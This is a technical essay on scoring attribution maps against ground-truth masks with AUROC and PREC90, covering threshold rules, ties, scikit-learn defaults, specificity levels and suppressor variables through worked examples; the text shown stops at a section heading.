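In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the conclusion many researchers have drawn from such results, that AUPRC is better than AUROC for imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing to support it, and another 135 cite only papers that never make it. One of the 424 is a paper on attribution maps by Budding, Eitel, Ritter and Haufe, two of whom also worked on the 2022 benchmark.

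Their main argument starts from a way of writing the two areas so that they can be compared. For scores without ties,

AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)
AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) · mean of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

Both means are over the scores t of the positives. FPR(t) is the false-positive rate at the threshold t, and F(t) is the share of all cases above it. In the ten-feature map, the false-positive rates at the three important features are 0, 1/7 and 3/7. Their mean is 4/21, so the AUROC is again 1 − 4/21 = 17/21. Apart from the fixed prevalence, the two areas differ only because AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by F(t). Since F(t) is small near the top of the ranking, false positives there lower AUPRC the most.

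McDermott and colleagues then compare how much each score rises when a single mistake is corrected, where a mistake is a negative ranked immediately above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUROC by 1/(PN) anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. The ten-feature map has two such mistakes, at places 2–3 and 5–6, and correcting either one raises AUROC to 18/21. Correcting the upper one raises average precision from 0.72 to 0.83, while correcting the lower one raises it only to 0.76.

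On this view, the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which errors do the most harm. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how users will apply a model, or when missing a positive is the worse error, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not at stake, as when choosing a few candidate molecules for costly experiments.

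The condition about fairness comes from a further result that, under certain assumptions, optimising AUPRC favours groups in which positives are common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. Repeatedly choosing the best of several random reorderings by AUPRC helped the group with more positives and lowered the other group's AUROC, whereas choosing by AUROC improved both. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives, but the predicted bias grew with the difference between the rates. If an experimenter pools pixels from images with large and small objects, AUPRC could similarly favour methods that do well on the large objects.

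The reply's mathematics is convincing, and the copying example supports its claim that imbalance alone does not inflate AUROC. It gives less reassurance, though, that a map with an AUROC of 0.93 is good. McDermott and colleagues answer that a score used to compare models needs to rank them correctly, and that its absolute value doesn't matter for this purpose. But readers of a benchmark also want to know whether the best method is good enough to use, and unimportant pixels that every method gets right can raise all the scores without making any map more useful.

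Wilming and colleagues consider false positives the worse error, so the argument supports adding a score to their benchmark that focuses on the pixels with the highest attributions. This reason would be just as strong if half of the pixels were important. McDermott and colleagues did not analyse single-threshold scores, such as PREC90, and left them for future work.

### ROC curves in other studies of attribution

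Some ROC curves in the attribution literature don't come from comparing one map with one yes/no mask, and the area under some of these curves doesn't have the meaning given above.

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generate images of ten classes, nine with a simple cell and one without. Some cells differ only in a detail, such as a bar across the middle or the colour of the border. The reference map has three levels: 0 for the background, 0.4 for the body of the cell and 0.9 for the detail that distinguishes its class. To compare an attribution map with the reference, they divide it by its largest absolute value and sort its pixels into five bands (two positive, two negative and one around zero). A pixel of the cell counts as a true positive only if it falls into the band that matches its reference level.

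They then lower the two positive thresholds together, from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.025 and 0.225, and mirror them on the negative side. With these rules, lowering a threshold can turn a correct pixel into an error. A cell-body pixel with a score of 0.35 starts in the right band, but becomes a false positive once the upper threshold drops below 0.35, because it is then in the band for distinguishing details. The curves therefore need not run from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under them is not the share of correctly ordered pairs. Rescaling also affects the result, because when the map is divided by its maximum, a single extreme pixel shrinks all the other scores and may push them below the thresholds.

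Tjoa and Guan tested eight attribution methods on three types of network, and most of the curves lay in the region that normally indicates poor detection. Deconvolution appeared to do best because its sensitivity rose fastest relative to its false-positive rate. They warn that this is misleading because deconvolution covered the images with a grid of spurious spots, so it had many false positives from the start. An ordinary ROC curve begins with no detected features, so it would have counted those spots against the method.

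Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) also use ROC curves in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, but they treat an attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test about a model. For example, a user may want to know whether raising a feature, such as a loan applicant's income, would raise the model's output, or whether the output reacts to small changes in a feature at all. The user answers yes if the attribution exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity and specificity describe how often such answers are right, and in the theory they refer to the worst case over all models under consideration.

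Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and the SHAP family. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for some baseline. In a linear one, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. For these methods, and for model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the theorem states that

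specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In a ROC plot, the worst case therefore lies on or below the diagonal, which represents random guessing. To see why, suppose two models with one feature both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, but near that input one is rising and the other is falling. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both models, so no threshold on it can tell them apart.

Bilodeau and colleagues checked whether trained networks do better than the worst case. For each of five tabular and three image datasets, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. To get the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. The ROC curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to the diagonal. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes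 did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

These results do not imply that SHAP must have an AUROC near 0.5 in a benchmark with a mask. The theorem is about the worst model in a large class, while a benchmark uses particular models. A data-based mask also describes the data rather than the model's response to an edit. The experiments apply one threshold to attributions from different features and examples, so differences in scale can lower the curve even if the order within each map is good. The findings are most relevant to model-based masks built from small changes to single features. To test how a model responds to such changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest evaluating it repeatedly instead of computing attributions. They calculate that, for ten features and models whose output cannot change too abruptly, roughly 20,000 evaluations are enough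 to detect a reaction to a 5% change with perfect specificity and more than 90% sensitivity.

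## Choosing the threshold and computing PREC90

AUROC combines all thresholds, whereas PREC90 uses a single high one, which Wilming and colleagues define as the lowest threshold with a specificity of at least 90%. The attribution methods in their benchmark do not have to supply their own cut-off, and they return scores on very different scales, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 would mean something different for each method. Fixing the specificity avoids this problem.

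### The procedure

With N unimportant features, a specificity of at least 90% means that at most a tenth of them may reach the threshold. The number allowed through is

k = ⌊0.1 · N⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The rest takes four steps:

1. Sort the unimportant features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Place the threshold just above the score of the unimportant feature in place k + 1, so close that no other score lies in between.
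3. Count the important features (TP) and the unimportant features (FP) that reach the threshold.
4. Compute PREC90 = TP/(TP + FP).

For example, suppose a map has 20 unimportant features and four important ones. The three highest scores among the unimportant features are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, and the important features score 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. Since k is 2, the threshold lies just above 0.50. Three important and two unimportant features reach it, so PREC90 is 3/5.

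Two mistakes are easy to make in the second step. Setting the threshold at 0.60, the score of the last unimportant feature allowed, excludes the important feature at 0.55 and gives a precision of 2/4. Setting it at exactly 0.50 includes a third unimportant feature, which lowers specificity to 85% and precision to 3/6.

Each map has its own threshold. In the 2022 benchmark, this applies to both global maps and maps for single images. Because the threshold changes with the map's scores, PREC90, like AUROC, depends only on their order.

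Finding the threshold also requires the mask, because only the mask shows which features are unimportant. A doctor looking at the map for a real patient has no mask, so they cannot find this threshold. A PREC90 of 0.6 in a benchmark therefore does not mean that 60% of the pixels that look bright to the doctor are important.

### A closed form for dense maps

In a dense map all scores differ, so features pass one at a time as the threshold falls. Each unimportant feature that passes lowers specificity by 1/N, and the (k + 1)th would take it below 90%. The lowest permitted threshold therefore stops just short of that feature, after letting exactly k unimportant features through. This gives

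PREC90 = TP/(TP + k)

where TP is the number of important features that outscore the unimportant feature in place k + 1. Because P and N are known before anyone computes a map, k is the same for every dense map with the same mask. Only TP can vary.

The best possible map ranks all P important features first, but the threshold still falls until k unimportant ones have passed. Its score is

P/(P + k)

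which is below 1 whenever N is at least 10. In the second experiment by Wilming and colleagues, 8 of the 64 pixels are important and 56 are not. Here k = ⌊5.6⌋ = 5, the actual specificity is 51/56, or 91.1%, and a perfect dense map scores 8/13, or 0.615.

### What a random order scores

A score needs a chance value for comparison as well as a ceiling. Suppose a map puts the 64 pixels in a random order. For TP to equal j, the first 5 + j places must hold j important pixels and 5 unimportant ones, the next place must hold the sixth unimportant pixel, and the remaining 58 − j places must hold the other 8 − j important pixels. Counting these arrangements gives

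P(TP = j) = C(5 + j, j) · C(58 − j, 8 − j) / C(64, 8)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n.

| TP | PREC90 | Probability in a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 0.167 | 35.8% |
| 2 | 0.286 | 15.4% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.9% |
| 5 to 8 | 0.500 to 0.615 | 0.1% |

The average is 0.125, which is exactly the prevalence, 8/64. This holds for every dense map in random order as long as k is at least 1. To see why, multiply the score j/(j + k) by the first factor of the probability:

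j/(j + k) · C(k + j, j) = C(k + j − 1, j − 1)

The right-hand side is the corresponding factor for a map with one fewer important feature. Summing over all j therefore counts the C(P + N − 1, P − 1) arrangements of P − 1 important and N unimportant features. Dividing by the number of arrangements of the full map, C(P + N, P), gives P/(P + N).

A random order scores zero 43% of the time, and the standard deviation is 0.12, about as large as the average. Wilming and colleagues plot medians and quartiles over 100 datasets. For random orders with 8 important pixels, the lower quartile would be 0 and the median and upper quartile would both be 0.167, so a median slightly above the prevalence does not show that a method works. The average over 200 independent random orders would have a standard error of only 0.009. As with AUROC, the smoothness of real maps makes the true uncertainty larger.

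### The effect of input size

The ceiling falls as the ratio of unimportant to important features rises. The tetromino images in *XAI-TRIS* have 64 important pixels out of 4,096, so N is 4,032 and k is 403. A perfect dense map then scores 64/467, or 0.137. The chance value is 64/4,096, or 0.016.

The number of pixels alone has little effect on the ceiling. If each pixel of the 8 × 8 image became a block of 8 × 8 pixels, there would be 512 important and 3,584 unimportant pixels, k would be 358, and the ceiling would be 0.589 instead of 0.615. The difference comes from rounding k down.

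PREC90 values from images with different masks are therefore hard to compare. A score of 0.10 is below chance when 8 of 64 pixels are important. When 64 of 4,096 are important, it means that about 45 of the 64 have passed. One remedy is to rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1:

(PREC90 − prevalence) / (P/(P + k) − prevalence)

This changes the two scores of 0.10 to −0.05 and 0.69. For dense maps, the ceiling is at most ten times the chance value, however low the prevalence.

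The same problem arises between experiments. Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob of the class pattern for their second experiment, and the PREC90 of several methods dropped markedly, which they attribute to the greater overlap between signal and distractor. But if the two blobs were equally large, removing one also lowered the chance value from 0.25 to 0.125 and the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.615, so some drop would have occurred even if the task had been no harder.

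Blank borders can raise AUROC while lowering PREC90. The ten-feature map I U I U U I U U U U has seven unimportant features, so k is 0, only the first feature passes, and PREC90 is 1. Adding 70 unimportant features that score lower than all the others raises k to 7. All ten original features now pass, three of them important, so PREC90 falls to 3/10. The same addition raises AUROC from 0.81 to 0.98. Cropping an image before scoring can therefore change both scores greatly.

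### Fewer than ten unimportant features

With fewer than ten unimportant features, as in a small table of patient data or an image divided into a few regions, k is 0. If an important feature ranks first, PREC90 is 1, regardless of how many other important features fall below the threshold. If an unimportant feature ranks first, no feature can pass the threshold, so precision is 0/0, which is undefined.

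In the suppressor example, x₁ is the only important feature under the data-based mask. The map of absolute weights ranks the suppressor x₂ first, so the map's PREC90 is undefined. The map of covariances ranks x₁ first and has a PREC90 of 1.

Leaving out the undefined cases would bias the result badly, because every remaining map scores 1. Counting the undefined cases as 0 is better, because a random order then averages P/(P + N), the probability that an important feature comes first. This is also the chance value for larger inputs.

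*Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, contains a function that returns precision and sensitivity at every threshold. The function adds a final point with precision 1 and sensitivity 0 so that a plotted curve starts at the axis. If a script uses this point when no feature passes the threshold, it will give a perfect score to a map whose top feature is wrong.

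A mask can also contain no important features, in which case precision is 0 or undefined, however good the map is. Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) had such masks in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, where only one of the benchmark's two classes had artificial lesions. They scored only images from that class.

### Ties

The procedure also works when scores are tied, but fewer than k unimportant features may then pass. Tied features pass or fail together, so if including a tied group would lower specificity below 90%, the threshold must stay above that group's score.

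In a sparse map, the largest group of tied pixels is usually the one at zero. For example, a map of the 8 × 8 image might give one important pixel a score of 1 and all other pixels 0. At a threshold of zero, every pixel passes and specificity is 0%, so the threshold must be above zero. Only one pixel then passes, and PREC90 is 1/1. This is higher than the 0.615 of a perfect dense map, even though the sparse map identifies only one of the eight important pixels and has an AUROC of only 0.56.

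Some methods produce many ties by design. Permutation feature importance shuffles one feature at a time and records how much the model's error rate rises. With a limited number of images, the error rate can change only in steps, and for many pixels it may not change at all. Anchors, another method in the 2022 benchmark, looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction stable. Wilming and colleagues note that AUROC penalises sparsity while PREC90 does not. The threshold rule can even favour sparse maps, because they can avoid the k false positives that every dense map must include.

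Coarse maps benefit in a similar way. Suppose a method scores blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, and the eight important pixels fill the two top-ranked blocks. One unimportant block can pass the threshold, which adds four false positives, but a second would bring the total to eight, over the limit of five. PREC90 is then 8/12, or 0.667, which is higher than any dense map of this image can reach.

Breaking ties at random makes sparse and dense maps comparable. The experimenter adds noise smaller than the smallest gap between different scores, computes PREC90, and averages over many repetitions. The map with a single highlighted pixel then scores 0.25 on average instead of 1, which is still twice the chance value but far below the score of a perfect map.

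When scores are tied, precision also depends on whether a feature must score *at least* the threshold or *above* it to pass. Some scripts set the threshold to the 90th percentile of the unimportant features' scores, which is 0 for the map with a single highlighted pixel. All 64 pixels then pass under the "at least" rule, giving a precision of 0.125, while only the highlighted pixel passes under the "above" rule, giving a precision of 1. For dense maps, the two rules select the same features as long as the script uses the same rule to find the threshold and to count the features.

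### What common software computes

The ceiling raises a question about Wilming and colleagues' report that the AUROC and PREC90 of four methods were "approaching perfect performance" when the signal was strongest. In their main experiment, all important pixels are in the left half of the image, so at most 32 are important and at least 32 are not. In a dense map, at least three unimportant pixels must therefore pass the threshold, and PREC90 cannot exceed 32/35, or 0.91. If the two blobs were equally large, the limit was 0.80. One of the four methods uses the covariance of each pixel with the model's output, which almost never produces ties, so the limit should apply to it.

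"Perfect" might mean close to the ceiling, or the remark might apply mainly to AUROC. But a common software default would produce scores of 1. Wilming and colleagues trained some of their classifiers with scikit-learn, whose function *sklearn.metrics.roc_curve* returns the false-positive rate, sensitivity and threshold for each point on an ROC curve. According to its documentation, the function by default drops points that lie on a straight line between their neighbours. This makes plots lighter and leaves AUROC unchanged, but it removes thresholds that PREC90 needs.

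For a perfect dense map of 8 important and 56 unimportant pixels, the curve runs straight up until all 8 important pixels have passed, then straight to the right. The function keeps only the corner, the two ends of the curve and the first threshold. It drops the threshold at which five unimportant pixels pass, so the lowest remaining threshold with a specificity of at least 90% is the one at the corner, where precision is 8/8.

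In any dense map, dropping points leaves TP unchanged but can reduce the number of false positives. If the k-th unimportant feature comes directly before another unimportant one, the selected threshold moves back up to the last important feature that passed, and the unimportant features below it no longer count as false positives.

The table compares this version with the literal rule for 8 important and 56 unimportant pixels. It also includes a third version, which picks the threshold whose specificity is nearest to 90%. This third version lets six unimportant pixels through, because the resulting specificity of 89.3% is nearer to 90% than the 91.1% from letting five through.

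| Order of the pixels | Literal rule | Points dropped | Nearest to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 important pixels first | 0.615 | 1 | 0.571 |
| 4 unimportant pixels, then all 8 important ones | 0.615 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| 1 important pixel first, the other 7 last | 0.167 | 1 | 0.143 |
| Random order, on average | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.125 |

Dropping points has the advantage of separating the perfect map from the one that starts with four errors. The literal rule gives both maps the same score because five unimportant pixels pass the threshold in each. But dropping points also gives a perfect score to a map that finds one important pixel and ranks the other seven last, and it nearly doubles the chance value. It also measures precision at different specificities for different maps, anywhere from 90% to 100%.

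The near-perfect scores suggest, but don't establish, that Wilming and colleagues computed PREC90 from such a shortened curve. Their article states the literal rule, although the caption of its main results describes the score as precision at *approximately* 90% specificity. The instructions in the article's repository, braindatalab's *Scrutinizing XAI with linear ground-truth data* (2021), name the script that runs the evaluation but not the routine that finds the threshold. Scikit-learn has had the option to drop points since version 0.17, which was released years before the repository.

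Users who want the literal rule can set `drop_intermediate=False`. Since version 1.8, scikit-learn has also offered a more direct way, *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix_at_thresholds*, which returns the counts of true and false positives at every distinct score, from the highest threshold to the lowest. PREC90 is the precision at the last entry with at most 0.1 · N false positives. If even the first entry has more than that, no pixel may pass the threshold. As a quick test, a script should return 0.615 for a perfect dense map with 8 important and 56 unimportant pixels.

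Percentile functions need the same care because many interpolate between neighbouring scores by default. For 56 unimportant pixels, the interpolated 90th percentile lies halfway between the sixth- and seventh-highest scores. With that threshold, six of these pixels pass and specificity is 89.3%, slightly below the required 90%.

### Why 90%?

Wilming and colleagues explain why they use a high threshold, but not why they chose 90% over 80%, 95% or 99%.

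The earlier benchmark by Budding and colleagues used 99% specificity. They wanted a threshold high enough to exclude most of the unimportant pixels. The images had 140 × 192 pixels and contained two circular lesions, each ten pixels across, on a background of either artificial noise or a brain scan. The lesions cover roughly 157 of the 26,880 pixels. If all pixels count, the literal rule at 99% specificity leaves 267 unimportant pixels above the threshold, and a perfect dense map scores 0.37. At 90%, it would leave 2,672, and the same map would score 0.06.

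The label in their results figure also gives the specificity as *above* 99%, whereas the 2022 rule requires *at least* 90%. The difference between "above" and "at least" matters only when the limit on false positives is a whole number of features. With 40 unimportant pixels, "at least 90%" allows four false positives and "above 90%" allows three.

The specificity level can determine which of two methods scores higher, as with two dense maps of the image with 8 important and 56 unimportant pixels. Map A ranks three important pixels first, then 20 unimportant ones, then the rest. Map B ranks four unimportant pixels first, then all eight important ones.

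| Required specificity | k | Map A | Map B | Perfect map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

Map B has higher precision at 80% and 90% specificity, and map A has higher precision at 95%. At 99%, map A has a precision of 1, while map B may have no pixels that pass the threshold. Map A is better for a user who looks only at the two or three brightest pixels, and map B is better for someone who wants to see the whole object. The specificity level should therefore reflect how much of the map people will look at.

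The number of important features provides another guide. To give a perfect dense map a score of about c, the required specificity has to be

1 − P(1 − c)/(cN)

For 64 important pixels among 4,096 and c = 0.9, this level is 99.8%, which lets seven unimportant pixels through. For 8 among 64, it is 98.4%, but k is 0 and the score depends entirely on the top of the ranking. With so few pixels, no level gives both a ceiling near 1 and a score that depends on more than the first few ranks.

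Since the choice of specificity level can reverse a ranking of methods, an experimenter should fix the level before seeing the results and report PREC90 together with P, N and k. Computing precision at two or three levels takes almost no extra computation and shows whether the ranking depends on the level.

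## How false positives and false negatives change each score

Wilming and colleagues added PREC90 because they wanted a score that penalizes false positives much more than false negatives. The five invented maps below test whether it does. Each map has 8 important and 56 unimportant pixels, as in their second experiment, so AUROC compares 8 · 56 = 448 pairs. For PREC90, at most k = 5 unimportant pixels may pass the threshold.

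| Map | Pixels from highest to lowest score | AUROC | PREC90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 important, 56 unimportant | 448/448 = 1 | 8/13 = 0.615 |
| 2 | 3 important, then 61 pixels that all score exactly zero | 308/448 = 0.688 | 3/3 = 1 |
| 3 | 5 unimportant, 8 important, 51 unimportant | 408/448 = 0.911 | 8/13 = 0.615 |
| 4 | 6 unimportant, 8 important, 50 unimportant | 400/448 = 0.893 | 0/5 = 0 |
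| 5 | 4 important, 56 unimportant, 4 important | 224/448 = 0.5 | 4/9 = 0.444 |

The AUROC column gives the share of pairs in which the important pixel scores higher than the unimportant one. In Map 3, each of the 8 important pixels outscores 51 unimportant ones, giving 8 · 51 = 408 correct pairs. In Map 2, the three highlighted pixels score higher in all 168 of their pairs. The other five important pixels tie with every unimportant one, and each tie counts as half a correct pair, so these 280 ties add 140.

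Every map except Map 2 is dense, so its PREC90 threshold lies just above the sixth-highest unimportant pixel, and exactly five unimportant pixels pass. All eight important pixels also pass in Maps 1 and 3, none pass in Map 4, and four pass in Map 5. In Map 2, the threshold must stay above the tied zeros, so only the three highlighted pixels pass.

The two scores rank the maps differently. Map 4 is third by AUROC and last by PREC90. Map 2 is fourth by AUROC but first by PREC90, ahead of the perfect ranking.

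### The cost of a single error

Each wrongly ordered pair lowers AUROC by 1/(P·N), here 1/448 or about 0.002, wherever it lies in the ranking. A tied pair lowers it by half as much. McDermott and colleagues note that their result on correcting mistakes also applies to ties, so separating a tied pair in the right order raises AUROC by the same amount at the top of the ranking as at the bottom.

A wrongly ordered pair is both a false positive and a false negative, because at any threshold between the two scores the unimportant pixel passes and the important one does not. AUROC therefore has no setting that weights one kind of error more heavily. But a single misplaced important pixel can lower AUROC more than a single misplaced unimportant one. An unimportant pixel ranked at the very top is wrongly ordered with all 8 important pixels, which lowers AUROC by 8/448, or 1/N. An important pixel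 ranked at the very bottom is wrongly ordered with all 56 unimportant pixels, which lowers AUROC by 56/448, or 1/P.

A complete miss therefore lowers AUROC seven times as much as the worst possible false positive. This factor is N/P, the number of unimportant pixels divided by the number of important ones, so it grows as important pixels become rarer. With 64 important pixels among 4,096, it is 63. Wilming and colleagues wanted false positives to count more than misses, so they had good reason to look for a second score.

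The next table starts from the perfect Map 1 and moves a few pixels to the top or the bottom.

| Change to the perfect map | Loss in AUROC | Loss in PREC90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unimportant pixel moves to the top | 0.018 | 0 |
| 5 unimportant pixels move to the top | 0.089 | 0 |
| 6 unimportant pixels move to the top | 0.107 | 0.615 |
| 1 important pixel moves to the bottom | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| 4 important pixels move to the bottom | 0.5 | 0.171 |

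PREC90 penalizes missed pixels much less than AUROC does. Its range is also smaller (a random order averages 0.125 and a perfect dense map scores 0.615), but the difference remains after adjusting for this. One complete miss lowers the score by 25% of the distance between a perfect map and chance for AUROC, and by 6.5% for PREC90.

Ranking one unimportant pixel at the top does not lower PREC90, whereas missing one important pixel lowers it by 0.032. For small errors in a dense map, then, false negatives lower PREC90 more than false positives do.

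### Free false positives, then a collapse

The first five false positives don't lower PREC90, because even the perfect map has five unimportant pixels above the threshold, and it doesn't matter where they rank among the important ones. Of all the ways to order the 64 pixels by label, 1,287 reach the maximum PREC90 of 0.615, because they place all eight important pixels and five unimportant ones in the first 13 places. Only one of these orderings has an AUROC of 1.

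This matters when an experimenter wants to know whether an attribution method is entirely correct. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 neural networks by hand so that each detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. Because they know which atoms each network uses, they can record whether a method reaches an AUROC of 1 on every molecule that contains the group. In one of their examples, integrated gradients scored a carbon atom outside the group higher than a nitrogen-containing part of the group. Even one such reversal lowers AUROC below 1, but it might not change PREC90, because in a molecule with fewer than ten unimportant atoms PREC90 depends only on which atom scores highest.

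Once the false-positive allowance is used up, a small change in the map can greatly lower PREC90. Maps 3 and 4 differ only in one unimportant pixel, which ranks below the eight important pixels in Map 3 and above them in Map 4. This lowers AUROC from 0.911 to 0.893 and PREC90 from 0.615 to 0. If all eight important pixels have attribution values between 0.50 and 0.51, the sixth unimportant pixel only has to rise from 0.49 to 0.52 to cause these drops.

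Moving that pixel back down past the important ones, one place at a time, restores the score in unequal steps. Each swap raises AUROC by 1/448. The first raises PREC90 by 0.167, the second by 0.119 and the eighth by only 0.032. In general, when j important pixels pass after the swap, the gain is

k / [(j + k)(j + k − 1)]

Swaps that do not involve the sixth unimportant pixel leave PREC90 unchanged. For a dense map, the score depends only on where this pixel ranks among the important ones.

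Other scores with a fixed cut-off have similar gaps. Drug researchers rank candidate molecules and often report the enrichment factor, which compares the share of active molecules in the top few per cent with their share in the whole collection. *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* criticises the enrichment factor for ignoring the order within that top group and the ranking below it.

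PREC90 falls less abruptly when it is averaged over many images. If half of a method's maps look like Map 3 and half like Map 4, the mean PREC90 is 0.308, although no single map has that score. The median is less stable, dropping from 0.615 to 0 when the split changes from 51 maps like Map 3 and 49 like Map 4 to 49 and 51. Since Wilming and colleagues plot medians and quartiles, small changes in a method could shift their PREC90 results considerably. The mean would be a safer summary, and the full distribution of TP would be better still.

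### Do missed features influence PREC90?

Wilming and colleagues conclude from the high threshold that truly important features with low scores "do not influence this metric". Whether this is true depends on what "influence" means and on the type of map.

PREC90 does not depend on how far below the threshold a missed feature lies. In Map 5, four important pixels come last. If they move up to just below the sixth unimportant pixel, the order becomes 4 important, 6 unimportant, 4 important, 50 unimportant. AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.946, but PREC90 remains 4/9 because the four pixels are still below the threshold.

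For a dense map, PREC90 equals TP/(TP + 5), and each missed pixel lowers TP by one. Only TP can vary, so PREC90 ranks dense maps by how few important features they miss, even though it is meant to focus on false positives.

Put differently, PREC90 is sensitivity in other units. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* uses a quantity called ROC enrichment, which divides the share of active molecules found by the share of inactive ones found at the same threshold. Applied to a map, this is

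e = (TP/P) / (FP/N)

and precision is

PREC90 = e / (e + N/P)

In Map 5, half of the important pixels and 5/56 of the unimportant ones pass, so the ROC enrichment e is 5.6 and PREC90 is 5.6/(5.6 + 7) = 0.444. The article prefers ROC enrichment to the usual enrichment factor because ROC enrichment does not depend on the ratio of inactive to active molecules, which the experimenter chooses. PREC90 does depend on the corresponding ratio for pixels, N/P, the number of unimportant pixels divided by the number of important ones. Sensitivity, e and PREC90 all rank dense maps with the same mask in the same order.

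Precision is still more lenient than sensitivity, because TP appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If a dense map finds only half of the important features, it keeps this fraction of the highest possible PREC90:

(P + k) / (P + 2k)

With 8 important pixels and k = 5, missing half of the important pixels leaves 13/18, or 72%, of the score. This is more consistent with another remark by Wilming and colleagues, that PREC90 is designed to ignore "most" false negatives, than with the claim that false negatives have no influence. False negatives lower the score more when important features are rare. With 64 important pixels among 4,096, k is 403, and missing half of the important pixels leaves 54% of the score.

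In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues found a similar problem with a different version of precision. They select as many top-scoring pixels as there are important ones and calculate the share that is important. Because the number of selected pixels is fixed, each important pixel left out is replaced by an unimportant one, and the score drops even if the model never used the missing pixel. They observe that such scores penalise false negatives harshly. PREC90 instead fixes the number of unimportant pixels selected, but an experimenter still cannot vary one kind of error independently of the other.

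The claim that low-scoring important features have no influence is exactly true of Map 2. All five missed pixels score zero and no unimportant pixel passes the threshold, so precision is 3/3, or 1. It would also be 1 if the map had found all eight important pixels. But misses lower PREC90 when a sparse map also contains false positives. If the map gives nonzero scores to *a* important and *b* unimportant pixels, with *b* between 1 and 5, PREC90 is a/(a + b). With two false positives, a map that finds three important pixels scores 0.6, and one that finds all eight scores 0.8.

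Sparse maps come closest to what Wilming and colleagues had in mind. Map 2 misses five of the eight important pixels and still has a PREC90 of 1, but giving a single unimportant pixel a nonzero score would lower its PREC90 to 0.75. The same change would lower its AUROC by at most 0.012.

### How suppressors act on the threshold

Wilming and colleagues worried most about false positives that were suppressor variables. These can lower PREC90 even though the number of false positives in a dense map is fixed. High-scoring suppressors raise the threshold, and important features that would otherwise have passed fall below it, which reduces TP.

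Suppose eight pixels in the upper right corner act as suppressors in the second experiment, and all of them score higher than the eight important pixels. The threshold is then the sixth-highest suppressor score, no important pixel exceeds it, and PREC90 is 0. AUROC is still 1 − 8/56 = 0.857, because the important pixels score higher than the other 48 unimportant ones.

The effect is much milder if the suppressors are mixed in with the important pixels. If the two groups alternate, starting with an important pixel, six important pixels rank above the sixth suppressor. PREC90 is then 6/11, or 0.545, and AUROC is 0.938. If the image had only five suppressors and all other unimportant pixels ranked below the important ones, PREC90 would be 0.615 however high the suppressors scored.

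This arithmetic may help explain why methods that highlight suppressors lost less in AUROC than in PREC90 in that experiment. Wilming and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the imbalance between important and unimportant pixels, which in their view biases AUROC upwards. A more specific reason could be that suppressors are only a small part of the unimportant pixels. Each one lowers AUROC by at most 1/56, while six can reduce PREC90 to zero.

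PREC90 can therefore reveal suppressors that have little effect on AUROC, which supports the decision to report it. But a low PREC90 does not identify the cause. Map 5 scores 0.444 because it ranks half of the important pixels last. The rearranged version, with six unimportant pixels between two groups of four important ones, has the same score because a few unimportant pixels rank too high. Only AUROC distinguishes the two maps, at 0.5 for map 5 and 0.946 for the rearranged version. To separate the two causes, an experimenter can list the unimportant pixels above the threshold and check whether the pixel that sets the threshold is a suppressor.

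With very few features, the effect can be all or nothing. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, analyse a nonlinear example with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d:

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d
y = the sign of s₁s₂

The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which removes the distractor from both signals, so x₃ is a suppressor. The absolute gradients of this product with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are proportional to |s₂|, |s₁| and |s₁ − s₂|, so the suppressor's gradient is generally not zero.

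The class depends jointly on x₁ and x₂. If the mask marks these two features as important, both scores follow from these gradients. When s₁ and s₂ have opposite signs, as they do for every input in the negative class, |s₁ − s₂| equals |s₁| + |s₂|. The suppressor ranks above both important features, so AUROC is 0 and PREC90 is undefined. When the signs agree, an important feature always ranks first, so PREC90 is 1. However, for 59% of these inputs the suppressor ranks above the other important feature, and AUROC is 0.5.

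### Which score varies more by chance

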